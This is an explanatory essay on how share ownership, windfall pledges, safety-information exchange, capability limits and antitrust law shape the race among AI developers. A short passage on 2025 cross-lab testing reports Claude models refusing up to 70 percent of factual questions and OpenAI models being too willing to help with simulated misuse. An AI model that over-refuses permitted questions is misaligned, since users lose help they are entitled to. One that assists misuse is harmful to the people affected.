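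Amazon and Google cannot vote their shares in Anthropic. Anthropic's seven founders keep control through a single special share, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that the founders' projected voting power is 50.1 percent.

Microsoft got 27 percent of OpenAI in a restructuring in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code*, and still held about that much in March 2026. Nvidia has stakes in several developers. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Google each committed $10 billion to a private sale of Anthropic stock, in which Microsoft also took part. Nvidia also has a stake of about $21 billion in SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to a filing TechSpot found. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Nvidia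 would invest $30 billion in it and Amazon up to $50 billion.

| Owner | Developers it has invested in | Its own models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | MAI |
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Nova |
| Google | Anthropic | Gemini |
| Nvidia | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (through SpaceX) | Nemotron |

These holdings are growing quickly. Nvidia (2026) reported that its non-marketable securities, which are mostly stakes in private companies, rose from $22.3 billion to $43.4 billion between January and April, though not all of that is in AI developers.

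Hanson meant rivals that own big shares in *each other*. Google owns part of Anthropic, but Anthropic gets nothing if Google wins. In a race between just these two, Google's enmity would be about 0.87 and Anthropic's would still be 1.

In the race model, the leader's safety depends on how much the follower wants to overtake. If Anthropic leads by 0.3, Google's stake makes Google less eager to overtake, so Anthropic can raise its safety from 0.30 to about 0.35. If Google leads, Anthropic is as eager to overtake as before, and Google's safety stays at 0.30. A one-way stake therefore makes the race slightly safer, but only when the part-owned company is ahead.

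Business ties may matter more than the shares. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of cloud companies, which keep a fee. So Google earns a good deal from Anthropic's success, apart from any dividends. These ties resemble the interdependence on Hanson's 2008 list.

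The same ties can carry information. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud partners may gain insight into its operations that could help their competing products. A company that rents out chips can at least see how many its customer uses, which tells it something about the customer's progress. Sharing know-how requires a more specific agreement. When Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting Apple stock in 1997, a case Lichtenberg compares with this one, the two companies also signed a patent licence. The licence, rather than the stock, let each company use the other's inventions.

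### An investor that owns several rivals

*Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, a European Corporate Governance Institute paper, distinguishes between two arrangements that economists call overlapping ownership. In cross-shareholding, firms own shares in each other, while in common ownership, investment funds own shares in several competing firms. Nvidia's position is more like a fund's, although it also publishes its own models.

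Suppose an outside investor owns 10 percent of each of two firms racing for a prize worth 100. The investor gets 10 whichever firm wins, so it has no reason to want a reckless race. But the founders and employees of each firm mostly own shares in that firm alone, so their enmity stays at 1. The investor's indifference to who wins affects the race only if the investor can influence how founders and employees behave, and holders of non-voting stock have little formal power to do so. Nvidia also sells chips to the competitors, so it may profit from a race in which everyone spends more.

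Common ownership will probably increase now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, because funds that hold the whole market will own Anthropic along with Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

### Whether overlapping ownership softens competition

In the best-known theory of how overlapping ownership affects research, the effect depends on leaks. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2019) models firms that spend money on research to cut their costs, while some of what each learns spills over to the others. A firm with a stake in its rivals' profits considers how its actions affect them, which gives it reasons both to do more research and to do less.

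Suppose a firm is considering research that costs 10. The research would earn the firm 8 and, through leaks, save its rival 6. An independent firm would turn this down, but one that owns 40 percent of the rival would count another 2.4 and go ahead. Now suppose the research would earn the firm 12, but 10 of that would be profit taken from the rival. An independent firm would go ahead, but the part-owner would subtract 4 for its share of the rival's loss and turn it down.

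López and Vives find that when spillovers are large enough, more overlapping ownership raises both research and output. When spillovers are small, because companies keep their discoveries to themselves, more overlapping ownership lowers both. In between, it raises research but lowers output. Hanson listed shares and leaks as separate ways of limiting inequality, but in this model shares in rivals encourage research only if leaks are already strong.

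Economists disagree about whether this is good for the public. López and Vives (2017), in an earlier version of the paper, found the case for overlapping ownership much weaker when judged by the benefit to consumers alone. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) studied firms' decisions to enter a market and concluded that more overlapping ownership usually does harm, because it softens competition and keeps new firms out. Having fewer AI developers could make the race safer, as it does in several race models, but it would also bring the world closer to a winner-take-all outcome.

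The statistical evidence is mixed. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) estimated that common ownership by large funds had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 percent. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) reworked the airline data and found that the result came from the airlines' market shares, not from who owned the airlines. Antón, Ederer and colleagues found that common ownership was associated with more innovation where firms used similar technology and less where they sold competing products, much as López and Vives predict. The leading AI developers use similar technology and sell competing products, so the finding doesn't show which effect would be larger for them.

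Kostovetsky and Manconi found that firms with the same institutional owners cite each other's patents more, which suggests that common ownership helps research spread.

Drug start-ups may be a closer comparison with AI, because a few investors fund many companies chasing the same discovery. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) studied venture capital firms that owned shares in several of these start-ups. The firms held back projects at start-ups that had fallen behind and withheld money from them. This avoids duplicated work and suits an investor who profits whichever company succeeds, but it also widens the capability gap between the companies. If AI investors behaved the same way, overlapping ownership would make the financial gains more equal but leave one developer further ahead.

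### The Windfall Clause

A promise to give away extreme profits could reduce what a developer gains by winning, without any swap of shares. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such a promise, the Windfall Clause, in 2020. A company that signs it commits to donate a large part of its profits to good causes if those profits ever become enormous relative to world output. One percent of world output is now over $1 trillion a year, more than any company has ever earned, so signing costs a company almost nothing today.

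Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. The winner donates a share τ of the prize. Firms may not like where the money goes, and the model measures this with "donation enmity", *d*, which is 0 if a donation is as good as keeping the money and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies enmity by

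(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*)

and multiplies the value of the prize by 1 − τ*d*.

In the race with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety and expected payoff are both 0.3. In this example, *d* is 0.4.

| Share of the prize pledged | Enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
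| 80% | 0.29 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

Pledging four-fifths of the prize benefits both the leader and the follower. It more than doubles what the leader can expect to receive, because without the clause the leader would probably cause a disaster and get nothing.

Firms that don't yet know who is ahead may also want to join. In a typical case with two firms, Bova and colleagues find that both do better by pledging the *entire* prize if *d* is at most about 0.4. Firms are more willing to pledge when the race is more dangerous, since they have more to gain from calming it. With enough competitors, a firm would sign even if it would rather see a rival win than the money go to the chosen causes. The clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so that no firm can benefit without signing.

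These results depend heavily on how strongly safety responds to enmity in the original model. If luck affects who wins, as in the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, reducing enmity removes less danger, so the clause benefits the firms less.

### Whether the winner would pay

Bova and colleagues argue that the promise is credible because firms that learn their positions mid-race usually still prefer to have the clause. But this compares their choices before anybody has won. Once a firm has won, it has its AI and the danger has passed, so its payoff is 1 if it keeps everything and 0.68 if it pays. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this worry and cite O'Keefe's point that a company with such a windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

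Doubt about payment would weaken the clause from the start. If competitors expect the courts to enforce the 80 percent pledge only half the time, it affects their choices as a 40 percent pledge would, and the leader's safety is 0.42 instead of 1.

OpenAI has already replaced one promise of this kind. In 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and promised everything above the caps to the nonprofit that controlled it. The 2025 restructuring replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, about 26 percent of the company and rights to more. The foundation's shares and rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it still controls the company (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

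The foundation may well be richer under the new terms if OpenAI is merely very successful. But in the extreme case the limits were meant for, it would get perhaps a quarter of the profits, plus whatever its extra rights bring, instead of nearly all the profits. OpenAI made the change before there was any windfall to divide, while regulators could still bargain with it. It would be harder to hold a company to its commitments after it had won the race.

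Shares are somewhat more reliable than promises because their owners already hold them and can sell them before the race ends. But shares still depend on the winner respecting the legal system.

### Sharing safety information

Companies can also agree to exchange information directly, and the effect depends heavily on what they exchange. Sharing know-how reduces the leader's lead, while sharing a way to make a system safe with few resources reduces the burden of taking precautions.

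In the race model, each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If a shared method reduces that loss to a fraction *k* of a unit, the leader's safety becomes *D*/(*ke*). Halving the loss doubles the leader's safety, from 0.30 to 0.60 in the usual example, enough to offset a leak that halves the lead.

The two kinds of information can't always be separated. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI on human judgements, partly as safety research. Five years later, this method helped make ChatGPT a product that millions of people wanted to use. A test for dangerous abilities can also show a developer which abilities its model lacks.

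Warnings are easier to share safely, because knowing that a certain trick defeats a model's safeguards helps a rival fix its own model but not build a more capable one. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats, and worrying new capabilities. Outsiders can't tell how much the members share.

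Cooperation can also reduce leaks. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distilling Claude and said it was sharing technical signs of the activity with other AI companies. If that works, an agreement among the leading developers would narrow the gaps between them while increasing their lead over other developers.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards off. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 percent of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with simulated misuse. Each company learned about faults that its own tests might have missed, and neither had to explain how it trained its models.

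Around the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said OpenAI could still have access for safety testing. The two companies were therefore willing to exchange safety information while in dispute over know-how.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

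If OpenAI kept its promise, this would reduce the pressure on the leader to cut corners more than any share swap, because a follower that joins the leader stops competing with it. But it would also give the leader the follower's know-how, which would increase inequality between developers. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough for the promise to apply. A company that has spent years and many billions of dollars competing will rarely find that a rival meets both conditions, and its investors might object if it did.

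### A common limit on capability

In late November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of agreement. Developers would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

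Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought a limit on perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. That seems likely, since reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer at the limit could keep improving its models that way.

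The figures are progress information. OpenAI can use them to see roughly where Anthropic stands on one measure, but they don't help it reach the same level. Companies that agreed to a limit would need to share much more of this information, because each would want to know that the others' unreleased models were also below the limit.

A common limit could also narrow the gap. If the leader has to wait at each limit while it proves that its safeguards work, followers can catch up to the same limit, as in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The follower's progress is harmless in that model, but in practice a careless follower might add some danger.

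Neither company can do this alone without falling behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets its AI to improve itself. A company that expects this has a strong reason to want any limit to apply to its rivals too.

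### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement that binds everyone may be illegal. When competitors plainly agree to fix prices or restrict output, American courts condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits, and an agreement to hold back better products could look like one of these. The courts judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the gain.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence for an agreement between competitors. A society of American engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, holding that competitors can't excuse an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

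Suspicion of such agreements is reasonable. In the 1950s American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls, the kind of exchange safety advocates want. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used the arrangement to delay the controls, since no company had to fear that another would install better ones first. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt and accepted a ban on such practices. AI developers that agreed on how much safety work was enough could similarly agree to do less of it.

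Antitrust law also restricts acquisitions that reduce competition, including purchases of partial stakes, and generally stops one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024 while regulators were examining their relationship. Lina Khan opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission. Lichtenberg reports that she told Axios in November that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Non-voting shares ease some of these concerns but remove the owner's power to ask for restraint.

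One reply is that much useful cooperation doesn't restrict competition. American regulators said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of information about cyberattacks were unlikely to break antitrust law, and Congress explicitly protected such exchanges the following year. Reports of dangerous model behaviour are similar in that they don't need to include prices, customers, training methods or release dates.

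Joint research also has some protection. A 1984 American law requires courts to weigh the benefits of research ventures between competitors, and companies that notify the government of a venture face smaller damages if they lose a case. European law can exempt an agreement that promotes technical progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines possible conflicts between European competition law and several proposals for cooperation on AI, and suggests ways to design the proposals to avoid them.

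None of this clearly covers a limit on capability, which would directly affect what companies may sell and when. The safest legal route is for a government to impose the limit, since companies that obey a regulation are not conspiring. Otherwise, each company could adopt its own policy and let independent evaluators publish whether it complies. Competitors may lawfully watch one another and make similar decisions, provided they don't agree to do so, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models need little more than that. This arrangement would be fragile, though, because any company could change its policy as soon as it thought it could win.
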